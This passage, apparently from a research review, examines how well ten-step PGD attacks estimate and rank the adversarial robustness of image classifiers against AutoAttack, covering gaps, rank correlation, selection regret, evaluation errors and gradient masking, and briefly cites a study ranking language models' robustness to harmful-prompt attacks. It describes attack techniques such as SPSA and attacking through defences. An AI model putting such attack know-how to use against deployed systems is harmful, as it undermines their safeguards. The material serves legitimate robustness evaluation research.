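| Attack | Robust accuracy | Gap to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 52.84% | 6.07 |
| PGD-50 | 51.97% | 5.20 |
| AutoAttack | 46.77% | – |

When all three attacks are run on the same checkpoints, the gap between PGD-10 and AutoAttack is 5 to 6 points. The gap grew to 7.00 points when training included random noise at the start of the attack and a penalty for inconsistent outputs.

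### Number of classes and image size

When a dataset has more classes, an untargeted attack has more wrong classes to choose between, so it might miss the easiest one more often. We can test this with Pan and Yao's results, because they used almost the same network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which have 10, 100 and 200 classes. In the table below, the percentage in brackets is the share of images surviving PGD-10 that AutoAttack breaks, again assuming that AutoAttack breaks everything PGD-10 does.

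| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step | 4.02 (8%) | 5.24 (20%) | 6.32 (27%) |
| Multi-step, weight averaging | 4.56 (8%) | 5.41 (17%) | 6.61 (25%) |
| N-FGSM, single-step | 5.87 (11%) | 5.72 (19%) | 6.73 (26%) |
| LIET, single-step | 6.70 (12%) | 6.00 (18%) | 6.76 (25%) |
| SSAT, single-step | 14.07 (27%) | 6.05 (24%) | 6.81 (36%) |
| Median of all methods | 5.76 | 5.80 | 6.75 |

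The number of classes explains little of the gap, in percentage points, between the ten-step figure and AutoAttack. The gap grew from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 for only 9 of the 21 methods, although the number of classes rose tenfold. From CIFAR-100 to Tiny-ImageNet, it grew for 19 of 20 methods, usually by about a point.

The shares in brackets show a clearer increase. On CIFAR-10, roughly one in ten images that survive PGD-10 fail AutoAttack for most of these methods, and on Tiny-ImageNet about one in four do. A 6-point gap is a larger relative error when PGD-10 accuracy is 25% than when it is 55%.

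ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, does not continue this trend. Doldo and colleagues compared their 1,000-step attack results with RobustBench's figures for the same twelve models. The differences were at most 1 point on four of the five ImageNet models, 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 points on CIFAR-100. PGD-10 would give slightly higher accuracies, so its gaps would be slightly larger. The 2019 CIFAR-10 network of Carmon and colleagues has a published accuracy of 62.01% under the 1,000-step attack and 59.53% under AutoAttack, a gap of 2.48 points.

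The ImageNet differences are probably too small. Xie and colleagues ran both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack on Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, and the accuracies under the two attacks differed by 2.2 and 2.0 points. Their PGD accuracies are within 0.3 points of Doldo and colleagues' figures for models with the same names, so the discrepancy comes mainly from the AutoAttack accuracies.

Different test images could explain the difference. The number of attack steps Doldo and colleagues report implies that they used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. An AutoAttack result from, say, 5,000 of those images would have a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

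Older ImageNet models can have larger gaps. On a ResNet-50, Croce and Hein measured 31.4% under 100-step PGD with five starts and 27.6% under AutoAttack. The 3.8-point gap has a standard error of about 0.6 points because they tested only 1,000 images. The number of classes alone therefore does not determine the size of the gap.

Doldo and colleagues suggest that PGD gives tighter estimates on higher-dimensional images. Tiny-ImageNet is evidence against this as a general rule, because its images and its gaps are both larger than those of CIFAR-100. The ImageNet models in their comparison also differ from the CIFAR models in architecture, training and perturbation limit, any of which could explain the smaller gap on ImageNet.

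### Perturbation limits, other norms and other tasks

For a fixed network, both attacks leave the clean accuracy unchanged at a perturbation limit of zero, and both can break every image at a very large limit. The gap is zero in both cases, so it has to rise and then fall in between rather than keep growing with the limit.

The data on where the gap peaks are poor. Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 results include one network with a limit of 4/255, on which 100-step PGD left 57.40% accuracy and AutoAttack left 56.51%. The 0.89-point gap is smaller than for most of the networks they tested at 8/255, but this is only one network.

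Mehouachi and Jabari trained and tested networks at perturbation limits from 2/255 to 16/255. Accuracy was higher under PGD-50 than under AutoAttack, and as the limit rises, the gap grows from 4.7 to 11.3 points for their own method but shrinks from 8.3 to 2.6 for N-FGSM. Neither trend is reliable, because the clean accuracies reported with the two sets of results differ by up to almost 10 points.

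Other results limit the ℓ₂ norm of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. An attack can then change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. The usual CIFAR-10 limit is 0.5, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack that spreads this evenly over all 3,072 pixel values changes each by 2.3/255.

Croce and Hein tested networks trained for each type of limit. The PGD column below is for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 100 steps and one start, so the gaps would probably be somewhat larger with a ten-step attack.

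| Architecture and dataset | Limit | Auto-PGD | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 51.72% | 49.25% | 2.47 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | ℓ₂, 0.5 | 69.62% | 69.24% | 0.38 |
| WRN-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 50.12% | 41.44% | 8.68 |
| WRN-28-4, CIFAR-10 | ℓ₂, 0.5 | 66.21% | 66.09% | 0.12 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel | 31.0% | 27.6% | 3.4 |
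| ResNet-50, ImageNet | ℓ₂, 3 | 31.5% | 28.3% | 3.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the ℓ₂ gap almost disappears for these two architectures. The largest ℓ₂ gap among the five CIFAR-10 networks tested was 1.79 points. Croce and Hein found that the choice of loss made only a marginal difference under this norm. On ImageNet, the gaps under the two norms are about the same, so ℓ₂ results are not always more reliable. The higher robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 under ℓ₂ show that its ℓ₂ limit is easier to withstand, which could explain part of the difference.

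These gaps do not apply to semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. If one wrong label counted as a successful attack, almost every image would fail even without an attack. Researchers therefore have to use another measure, such as the share of correctly labelled pixels, and a point on that scale is not equivalent to a point of classification accuracy.

### When the ten-step figure is lower than AutoAttack's

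If PGD-10 gives a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on the same images and under the same perturbation limit, and the network always gives the same answer to the same input, then PGD-10 has found adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed. Its figure is then the tighter upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

On ordinary models, the ten-step figure seldom falls far below AutoAttack's. In Croce and Hein's comparison, only one published result was lower than AutoAttack's, by 0.03 points, and it came from Qin and colleagues' run with 180 restarts. If ten steps give a clearly lower figure than AutoAttack, the tester should first suspect a mismatch or an error.

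For single-step training with a random start at 8/255, Mehouachi and Jabari report 0.00% accuracy under PGD-50 in one table and 35.77% under AutoAttack in another. These figures may come from different networks. If the networks were the same, AutoAttack would have missed adversarial examples that PGD-50 found for more than a third of the images. The clean accuracies also differ by 3.5 points, so it is more likely that the training collapsed in one set of runs and not in the other.

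Running the two attacks on different samples of images can have a smaller effect of the same kind. If a researcher runs PGD-10 on 1,000 random test images and compares the result with AutoAttack on all 10,000, the standard error of the PGD-10 figure is about 1.5 points for the WRN-34-20 with a gap of 2.16 points. The PGD-10 figure would then fall below AutoAttack's about 7% of the time. For a network with a gap of 4.4 points, the chance is well under 1%.

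Mistakes in the perturbation limit often come from rescaling. Many networks subtract a mean from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation, say 0.25. An attack on the rescaled image has to divide ε by 0.25 as well. If an attack on the original image uses this enlarged ε, the limit becomes 32/255 instead of 8/255, and PGD-10 accuracy falls far below the correct figure. The opposite mistake, using the original ε on the rescaled image, makes the attack too weak.

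Missing or incorrect clipping also lets the attack make invalid changes to pixels. A valid attack can only brighten a black pixel, so the error doubles the range of values that pixel can take. This matters most for images with large black or white areas, such as MNIST digits.

Doldo and colleagues' published algorithm enforces the limit ε but doesn't clip the image to the valid range. If their code doesn't either, their robust accuracies could be slightly too low. Any such effect was small for Carmon and colleagues' network, since Doldo and colleagues' 62.01% is close to the 61.86% that Croce and Hein obtained with 100 steps and five starts.

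Batch normalisation can distort the measured accuracy if the tester leaves the network in training mode. Its layers rescale the network's internal values with a mean and a variance. In evaluation mode these are stored averages, but in training mode they come from the current batch, so the prediction for one image depends on the others. An attack on a whole batch can then lower accuracy in ways that would not work against the finished network, though the measured accuracy can also be too high. Each forward pass in training mode also updates the stored averages, so a PGD-10 check during training can change the network it is measuring.

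By contrast, training mode is a legitimate choice for creating adversarial examples during training. On the six architectures that Pang and colleagues tested, switching to evaluation mode for this changed the gap by at most 0.34 points.

Some networks also add random noise or make random choices when they classify an image, so the same input can give different answers. If such a network misclassifies an image 5% of the time, an attack that checks after each of ten steps and stops at the first error has a 40% chance of counting the image as broken, even if the attack does not make errors more likely. Five restarts with one check each give a 23% chance. To avoid this bias, Croce and Hein classified each finished adversarial example five times and averaged the results. They also averaged 20 gradients at each attack step, because a single gradient depends on the network's random choices.

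AutoAttack can also fail. Its components are sometimes weaker attacks than plain PGD, although another component usually compensates. On one MNIST defence, PGD with steps of ε/4 left 20.27% accuracy and Auto-PGD with the same loss left 23.83%, but the full ensemble left 0%.

### Does PGD beat Auto-PGD?

Doldo and colleagues argue that plain PGD is often stronger than Auto-PGD, the attack used in two of AutoAttack's four components. In their tests on seven CIFAR models, PGD left a lower accuracy than Auto-PGD on five, by 7 to 12 points on four of those. Differences that large would be a serious problem for AutoAttack if they were real.

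One of the four networks is Carmon and colleagues', which Croce and Hein had tested five years earlier with the same loss and limit. Both groups report a clean accuracy of 89.69%, so they almost certainly tested the same weights.

| Attack on Carmon and colleagues' network | 2025 result | 2020 result |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, steps of ε/4 | 62.02% | 61.86% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy, five starts | 69.35% | 61.47% |
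| Square Attack | – | 66.63% |
| AutoAttack | – | 59.53% |

The PGD results agree to within 0.2 points, although the 2025 run used one start with up to 500 steps and the 2020 run used five starts with 100 steps each. The Auto-PGD results differ by almost 8 points. Fewer steps cannot explain this gap, because Doldo and colleagues report a total of 500 steps per surviving image, the same as in 2020. Their Auto-PGD run also did worse than Square Attack, which has no access to gradients. Since ordinary PGD works well with this network's gradients, that suggests an error in the Auto-PGD run.

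The other three models with large discrepancies show differences of similar size, which may have the same cause. On the remaining three of the seven, Auto-PGD was stronger by 0.5 points on one and 1.2 on another, and weaker by 0.2 on the third. This fits the larger comparison by Croce and Hein, in which Auto-PGD with cross-entropy beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 models.

An attack that beats Auto-PGD can still be weaker than AutoAttack. Doldo and colleagues report Auto-PGD results only for cross-entropy, the loss that PGD already uses, because switching to the DLR loss made only a marginal difference in their tests. Their published comparison also omits the targeted runs that find most of the additional errors on CIFAR-10. Even their successful PGD run on Carmon and colleagues' network left accuracy 2.5 points higher than AutoAttack did.

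## When does the short attack put models in the right order?

To choose well between models with PGD-10, a researcher needs the gap to AutoAttack to be about the same for all of them. The gap does not have to be small. For two models A and B,

$$\text{PGD}_A - \text{PGD}_B = (\text{AA}_A - \text{AA}_B) + (\text{gap}_A - \text{gap}_B)$$

where PGD and AA stand for robust accuracy under PGD-10 and AutoAttack. Suppose that AutoAttack gives 52% for A and 50% for B. If both gaps are 10 points, PGD-10 gives 62% and 60%, and the order is right. If A's gap is 1 point and B's is 4, PGD-10 gives 53% and 54%. Both figures are now closer to AutoAttack's, but the researcher chooses the wrong model.

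Checkpoints of a single network share an architecture and a training method, so the gap between PGD-10 and AutoAttack accuracy should vary less among them than among unrelated models. The gap may shrink as the network overfits, but this rarely changes the order of the checkpoints when PGD-10 accuracy falls by a lot. For example, if PGD-10 accuracy falls by 8 points after the best checkpoint while the gap shrinks from 5 points to 2, AutoAttack accuracy still falls by 5. If two checkpoints differ by only half a point under PGD-10, a slightly larger change in the gap can reverse their order.

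### Rank correlation and selection regret

Rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Spearman's version uses the difference dᵢ between each model's two ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Kendall's version looks at every pair of models and subtracts the share of pairs in opposite orders from the share in the same order.

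For example, Pang and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with five degrees of label smoothing:

| Label smoothing | PGD-10 | Rank | AutoAttack | Rank | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.60% | 5 | 52.19% | 5 | 4.41 |
| 0.1 | 56.88% | 4 | 52.74% | 2 | 4.14 |
| 0.2 | 57.31% | 3 | 53.00% | 1 | 4.31 |
| 0.3 | 57.55% | 2 | 52.70% | 4 | 4.85 |
| 0.4 | 57.63% | 1 | 52.71% | 3 | 4.92 |

One model has the same rank in both columns and the ranks of the other four each differ by two places, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6 × 16 / (5 × 24) = 0.2. Six of the ten pairs of models are in the same order under both attacks and four are not, so Kendall's correlation is also 0.2.

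Selection regret is the AutoAttack accuracy lost by choosing the best model under PGD-10 instead of the best under AutoAttack. A researcher using PGD-10 would choose a smoothing of 0.4, which has 52.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best setting, 0.2, has 53.00%, so the regret is 0.29 points, or 29 test images. The correlation is poor, but the regret is small because the four smoothed versions are almost equally robust.

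The correlation can also be high when the regret is large. Suppose PGD-10 puts 99 of 100 models in the right order but ranks the least robust one first. Spearman's correlation is still 0.94, but a researcher who picks the top-ranked model gets the worst one. Anyone choosing a single model should therefore look at the regret first.

On a ResNet-18, where the gap hardly changes with smoothing, all five networks ranked in the same order under both attacks, and the regret was zero. This agreement is partly luck, since the two best networks differ by only four images under AutoAttack.

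### Training settings

Training settings with large differences in robust accuracy usually rank in the same order under PGD-10 and AutoAttack. Across the three common values of weight decay on the WRN-34-10, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 46.43% to 48.72% and 52.19%, the same order as under PGD-10. PGD-10 exaggerated the total benefit, at 7.15 points instead of 5.76, because the more robust networks had larger gaps between their PGD-10 and AutoAttack accuracy. On the WRN-34-20, PGD-10 also exaggerated the benefit but kept the order.

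The choice of optimiser on a ResNet-18 gives a more mixed result:

| Optimiser | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with Nesterov momentum | 53.78% | 48.22% |
| SGD-GC | 53.62% | 48.33% |
| SGD with ordinary momentum | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| SGD-GCC | 53.40% | 48.51% |
| Adam | 48.87% | 44.04% |
| AdamW | 46.58% | 42.39% |

SGD-GC and SGD-GCC are variants of SGD that centre the gradients. PGD-10 and AutoAttack both separate the four SGD variants from Adam and AdamW by more than 4 points. Among the SGD variants, AutoAttack reverses the PGD-10 order, apart from a tie, but the regret is only 0.29 points. The reversal on this smaller network is probably due to chance, because the two attacks ordered the same four variants almost identically on the WRN-34-10.

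Pang and colleagues also tried nine combinations of weight decay, label smoothing, activation function and batch-normalisation mode. On the WRN-34-10, Spearman's correlation between the two attacks was 0.90, and the same combination ranked first under both. On the WRN-34-20, the regret was 0.27 points.

These regrets may be too low, because Pang and colleagues ran AutoAttack only on the checkpoint that PGD-10 had selected in each run. Another checkpoint from the same run might have been more accurate under AutoAttack, and the comparison leaves out any accuracy lost by not selecting it.

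### Training attacks that stop early

The clearest reversal in their results involves friendly adversarial training, which Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020). Standard adversarial training runs every attack step on every training image. The friendly version stops soon after the network first misclassifies the image. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) writes the rule as

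$$t_{\text{stop}} = \min\left(t_{\text{error}} + K,\; T\right)$$

where t_error is the step at which the first error occurs, K is a number of extra steps and T is the maximum. With T = 10 and K = 2, an attack that succeeds at step 3 stops at step 5. An attack that succeeds at step 9, or never, runs for all ten steps.

The attack stops early because a full attack can push images of one class deep into the region of another, mixing the training examples of different classes. Images just past the boundary avoid this problem, and shorter attacks also save computation. As the network becomes more robust, the attack needs more steps to cause an error, so the training examples get stronger over time.

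The first row below shows a WRN-34-10 that Pang and colleagues trained for 110 epochs, raising K by one at epoch 60 and again at epoch 100. The other rows show networks of the same architecture.

| Training | Weight decay | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack stopped early | 0.0005 | 88.81% | 56.41% | 49.81% | 6.60 |
| TRADES | 0.0002 | 85.17% | 54.58% | 51.54% | 3.04 |
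| Standard | 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% | 4.41 |
| TRADES | 0.0005 | 85.48% | 57.45% | 53.80% | 3.65 |

The early-stopped network leads the first TRADES network by 1.83 points under PGD-10 but trails it by 1.73 under AutoAttack. That TRADES network had a lower weight decay, so the comparison is not a fair test of the two methods. With equal weight decay, TRADES leads under both attacks. But a researcher who had only the first two networks and relied on PGD-10 would choose the one that is less robust under AutoAttack, with a regret of 1.73 points.

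Standard training also beats the early-stopped version under both attacks, but by only 0.19 points under PGD-10, compared with 2.38 under AutoAttack. On a small validation set, PGD-10 could easily misrank the two. As on the smaller ResNet-18, the short attack does not detect most of the robustness that the method loses in exchange for higher clean accuracy.

A plausible explanation for the wide gap is that early stopping leaves small margins, though these experiments do not test this. The network learns to correct its errors on images just past the boundary, so after a PGD-10 run the correct class may be only barely ahead. Suppose that two networks each resist PGD-10 on 56 of 100 images. The correct class leads by a score of less than 0.2 on 7 of those images in the first network and on 3 in the second. If AutoAttack can reduce each lead by another 0.2, the first network will still classify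 49 images correctly and the second 53.

The order can also reverse when the figures come from different attacks. Croce and Hein list three CIFAR-10 networks whose designers reported robust accuracies of 58%, 57.4% and 56.30%. AutoAttack gave 53.42%, 54.92% and 56.03%, which reverses the order. A stronger attack gives a lower figure for the same network, so a ranking of published figures partly reflects the strength of the attack each team used.

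### Why a high correlation can hide a poor choice

Pan and Yao's benchmark of fast training methods includes enough models to compare the full ranking with just the top of it. The correlations below are Spearman correlations, calculated from accuracies averaged over three seeds. The "top seven" are the seven methods with the highest PGD-10 accuracy.

| Dataset | Methods | Correlation, all methods | Correlation, top seven | Regret |
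|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21 | 0.90 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 21 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

On CIFAR-10, the same seven methods rank highest under both PGD-10 and AutoAttack, but PGD-10 puts them in a misleading order. Multi-step training with weight averaging ranks first under AutoAttack but seventh under PGD-10.

The correlation depends on how much the models differ in robustness compared with how much their gaps differ. Across all 21 methods, PGD-10 accuracy ranges from 43% to 57%, and most differences between methods are too large for the gaps to reverse. Among the top seven, accuracy varies by only 1.64 points while the gaps range from 4.56 to 7.05. If AutoAttack accuracies have a standard deviation of s and the gaps vary independently with a standard deviation of g, the ordinary (linear) correlation between the two attacks' results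 is

$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + g^2}}$$

With s = 4 and g = 1, the correlation is 0.97. For a group of similar models with s = 0.4 and the same g, it is 0.37. The attack is equally accurate in both cases, but the similar models are harder to tell apart.

On CIFAR-10, LIET, the single-step method that ranks first under PGD-10, leads multi-step training by 1.64 points under that attack but trails it by 0.50 under AutoAttack. Both differences are at least four times their standard error across seeds, so chance does not explain the reversal. On Tiny-ImageNet, the top two methods under PGD-10 differ by only 0.11 points, well within the variation between seeds, but by 0.98 under AutoAttack. More runs might have put those two methods in the right order under PGD-10, but they would not correct the order on CIFAR-10.

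*Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023) reports experiments by Kim, Park and colleagues, who trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluated them all with PGD-10. The networks differed in architecture, training method, optimiser, batch size and other settings. The researchers estimated that running AutoAttack on every network would take at least a year with six GPUs, because it took ten minutes per batch on a WRN-34-10.

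They studied the difference between a network's robust accuracy on training images and on test images. To check their choice of attack, they computed this difference with both PGD and AutoAttack for 30 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. The two results were almost linearly related, with two exceptions that they left for later work. This supports their use of PGD-10, but it is weaker evidence that PGD-10 ranks models correctly by robust accuracy. If PGD-10 overstates a model's accuracy by 7 points on both training and test images, the error cancels when one accuracy is subtracted from the other. But comparing that model with one whose accuracy is overstated by 3 points leaves an error of 4 points.

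Kim and colleagues also found that correlations can change when the set of models narrows. One predictor they tested is based on the margin by which a network classifies its most vulnerable attacked images. Its Kendall correlation with the train–test difference was 0.35 over all 1,344 networks, but −0.01 among those with a low loss on attacked training images. For another measure, the correlation strengthened from −0.02 to −0.50.

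They also warn about Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. PGD-10 might order the versions of each training method correctly but still misorder versions from different methods. If one method's gap is 3 points larger, its weakest version can rank above the other method's best.

### Comparisons of architectures

Architecture search depends on rankings more than any other use of a short attack, because it keeps only a few of its many candidates. Two datasets cover the same 6,466 small architectures, which come from a standard search benchmark called NAS-Bench-201. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, attacked networks with ordinary training. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, trained the architectures again on adversarial examples and compared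 the two sets of rankings. These are the Spearman correlations on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

| Accuracies compared | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM and PGD | 0.487 | 0.998 |
| Clean and PGD | 0.322 | 0.985 |
| Clean and FGSM | 0.891 | 0.989 |

After adversarial training, even a one-step attack ranks the architectures in almost the same order as 20-step PGD. After ordinary training, the rankings agree much less. The nearly linear loss of adversarially trained networks probably explains part of the difference.

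A search can nearly maximise accuracy under FGSM and still select architectures that fall far below the best under a stronger attack. Jung and colleagues ran searches that used FGSM accuracy at a limit of 1/255 as the score. The best method found architectures that averaged 69.10% under FGSM, close to the highest value in the set, 69.24%. Under 100 steps of Auto-PGD, the same architectures averaged 23.18%, about 31 points below the best available, 54.02%.

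Wu and colleagues found that, with adversarial training, the same search method reached an average of 48.1% accuracy under PGD when it used FGSM or PGD accuracy, compared with 48.2% for the architecture with the best average robustness. It reached 47.8% even when it used only clean accuracy.

Attacks are still needed despite the correlation of 0.985 between clean and PGD accuracy, because many of the 6,466 architectures are poor at everything, which raises the correlation. Wu and colleagues found that the clean and robust rankings agree well among the weaker architectures but differ more among the best ones. Their correlation table also leaves out AutoAttack, although they ran it on every architecture, so the correlation of 0.998 is between two attacks that both follow the cross-entropy gradient.

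*A³D* (2022), a platform that searches for both architectures and attacks, gives a less favourable example. A random search that scored architectures with FGSM found one with 41.6% accuracy under a stronger, automatically designed attack. A random search that scored them with the stronger attack found one with 49.4%. Some of the 7.8-point difference may be luck, because random searches try different candidates. Scoring with PGD-10 would probably also have worked better than scoring with FGSM.

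### Models with no robustness to rank

A short attack can rank models that are equally weak under a stronger one. Suppose four models have 30%, 20%, 10% and 5% accuracy under PGD-10, which would seem to show a clear winner, but AutoAttack reduces all four to 0%. The rank correlation is then undefined because the models tie under AutoAttack, and the regret is zero because every choice is equally bad.

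This can happen in any collection that includes many models without adversarial training. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) rated 326 ImageNet models by the geometric mean of their accuracies under FGSM and PGD, divided by clean accuracy. The geometric mean magnifies small differences near zero. A model with 40% accuracy under FGSM and 0.1% under PGD has a mean of 2%, while one with 40% and 0.4% has a mean of 4%. The second looks twice as robust because it classified 3 more images in 1,000 correctly under PGD.

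Hesse and colleagues report that AutoAttack leads to very similar conclusions. This is good support for their broad comparisons, such as the one between adversarial and ordinary training. But a large difference between those two groups is enough to produce agreement, even if the order among the ordinarily trained models is meaningless.

### Cheap proxies for language models

Researchers have begun to ask the same question about language models, where strong attacks take even more compute. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, compared three low-compute tests with an ensemble of six attacks, using 33 open models and 300 harmful prompts. Across model families, sending the prompts unmodified produced the ranking closest to the ensemble's, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94 and a Kendall correlation of 0.83. The other two tests had Spearman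 correlations of 0.79 and 0.90. However, direct prompting was a poor predictor of the ensemble's success rate, and among variants of one Llama model its linear correlation was only 0.62.

### Differences that are due to chance

Even with equal gaps, the test images can put two models in the wrong order. If a model resists the attack on a share p of all possible images, its measured accuracy on n random images has a standard error of

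$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 images and 0.5 points for 10,000. If a researcher tested two models on separate samples of 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be 2.2 points.

Using the same images for both models is much more precise, as in the choice between checkpoints. Suppose that two models give these results on 1,000 images:

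| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 460 | 50 |
| A wrong | 30 | 460 |

Model A has 51% and model B has 49%. The 2-point difference comes entirely from the 80 images on which they disagree, and its standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{50 + 30 - (50-30)^2/1000}}{1000} \approx 0.9 \text{ points}$$

The difference is therefore 2.2 times its standard error, which is fairly good evidence that A is better under this attack. If the samples were treated as independent, the difference would be less than one standard error. The paired calculation requires both models' results on each image, not just the two percentages.

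Detecting small differences still requires many images. If two models disagree on 8% of images, as they do here, it takes about 12,800 images for a half-point difference to equal two standard errors. The CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000.

Robust accuracy also varies between training runs. Pang and colleagues trained one TRADES configuration five times at each of two nearly identical perturbation limits. The standard deviation of AutoAttack accuracy was 0.10 points at one limit and 0.24 at the other. The difference between two single runs would therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.14 to 0.34 points from the random seed alone. The regret of 0.29 points in the label-smoothing example is within this range, so it is weak evidence that a smoothing of 0.2 is better than 0.4. The 1.73-point reversal with early-stopped attacks is far above the range.

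### Choosing the best of many

Chance inflates the best score more when more models are compared. Suppose 20 models are equally robust and each score has an independent error of 0.6 points, roughly the value for 1,000 shared images in the example above. The best score will exceed the true accuracy by 1.1 points on average. With 1,000 candidates, as in an architecture search, the average excess is 1.9 points. The excess is smaller for checkpoints from a single run because they make similar errors on the same images.

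Suppose the 20 models do differ, and their true accuracies also have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The winner will appear to be about 1.6 points better than the average model, but only half of that lead is real. The best model is about 1.1 points better than average, so the researcher loses around 0.3 points of accuracy by chance. Her estimate of the winner's accuracy will also be 0.8 points too high until she tests that model on new images.

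New images do not correct a second bias. PGD-10 accuracy is the sum of AutoAttack accuracy and the gap, so a model can come first because it is robust or because its gap is large. Choosing the highest PGD-10 accuracy therefore tends to select models with larger gaps than usual. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, this happened on all three datasets:

| Dataset | Best method under PGD-10 | Its gap | Median gap |
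|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LIET | 6.70 | 5.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | LIET | 6.00 | 5.80 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | FGSM-UAP | 7.85 | 6.75 |

Subtracting the median gap from the winner's PGD-10 accuracy would have overestimated its AutoAttack accuracy each time, by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

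## Which models resist ten steps without being robust?

Ordinary adversarially trained networks score 3 to 7 points higher under PGD-10 than under AutoAttack. Some other networks keep most of their accuracy under PGD and lose nearly all of it under a better attack. The usual cause is gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist inside the box but the gradient does not lead the attack to them.

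### Gradients that round to zero

Multiplying all of a network's scores by the same positive constant leaves its predictions unchanged but can make the cross-entropy gradient so small that it rounds to zero. Suppose the correct class has a score of 3 and two wrong classes have scores of 1 and 0. Brightening one pixel lowers the correct class's score at a rate of 0.2, raises the score of 1 at a rate of 0.1 and does not change the score of 0.

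| Constant | Scores | Probability of correct class | Gradient at the pixel | Sign the attack uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1, 0 | 0.84 | 0.043 | +1 |
| 10 | 30, 10, 0 | 0.999999998 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | +1 |
| 100 | 300, 100, 0 | 1 after rounding | 0 (exactly: 4 × 10⁻⁸⁶) | 0 |

Single precision, the usual number format, rounds anything below about 10⁻⁴⁵ in magnitude to zero. The tiny gradient in the second row doesn't weaken the attack, which uses only the gradient's sign. In the third row the gradient rounds to zero, so its sign is also zero and the pixel stays at its starting value however many steps the attack takes.

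Croce and Hein found this defect in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues (2019) with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. They ran six versions of PGD with cross-entropy, varying the step size and momentum, each with 100 steps and five starts. All six left accuracy at exactly 78.94%, as one would expect if the random starts caused the few errors and the steps did almost nothing. With the margin loss and steps of ε/4, accuracy fell to 40.28%, close to AutoAttack's 40.22%. Dividing the scores by a constant before computing the cross-entropy also revealed the defect, as described earlier. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, which was nearly right. Retesting their network with a standard PGD-10 would have overstated its robustness by almost 40 points.

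### Components without a useful gradient

One defence from 2017 compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it. Compression rounds numbers, and the output of a rounding step stays flat and then jumps, so its gradient is either zero or undefined. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, got round this with SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the loss alone. SPSA changes all the pixels at once by a small amount δ, in a random pattern v of +1s and −1s, and then tries the opposite change:

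$$g = \frac{L(x+\delta v) - L(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\, v$$

SPSA averages g over many patterns. Because δ is not infinitely small, the estimate can reflect a jump that the true gradient does not. On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, the compressed network had 15% accuracy on adversarial images made for the uncompressed one. SPSA reduced its accuracy to 0%.

PixelDefend purifies each image by altering it to raise its probability under a generative model. The gradient vanishes during backpropagation through this long procedure. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 was 75% in a replication of the original test and 10% under SPSA.

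Random components cause a different problem, because a gradient computed for one random choice may be wrong for the next. One ImageNet defence resizes and pads each image at random. Uesato and colleagues followed the gradient averaged over these choices and cut accuracy from 36% to about 1%. Croce and Hein also averaged gradients when they attacked three randomised CIFAR-10 models, and measured accuracies 5.9, 22.6 and 26.5 points below the published figures. They did not average in six other tests because the randomness had little influence. In seven of the nine tests, accuracy was more than 10 points below the published figure.

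Some defences fail in this way without masking gradients. The high-level guided denoiser, which won a 2017 competition for defences, passes each image through a cleaning network before the classifier. Both networks have usable gradients. The defence kept 75% accuracy in its white-box test, which attacked only the classifier, but accuracy fell to 0% when Uesato and colleagues ran PGD through both networks. A PGD-10 result is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the attack covers the whole system.

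### Rugged loss surfaces

A gradient can also be correct at each point and still fail to guide an attack to an adversarial example, if the loss has many small peaks. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained networks to give similar scores to an image and its adversarial version. They reported that this raised ImageNet accuracy under white-box PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%. They also proposed variants that take less computation and need no adversarial examples, including clean logit pairing, which pairs unaltered images, and logit squeezing, which penalises large scores.

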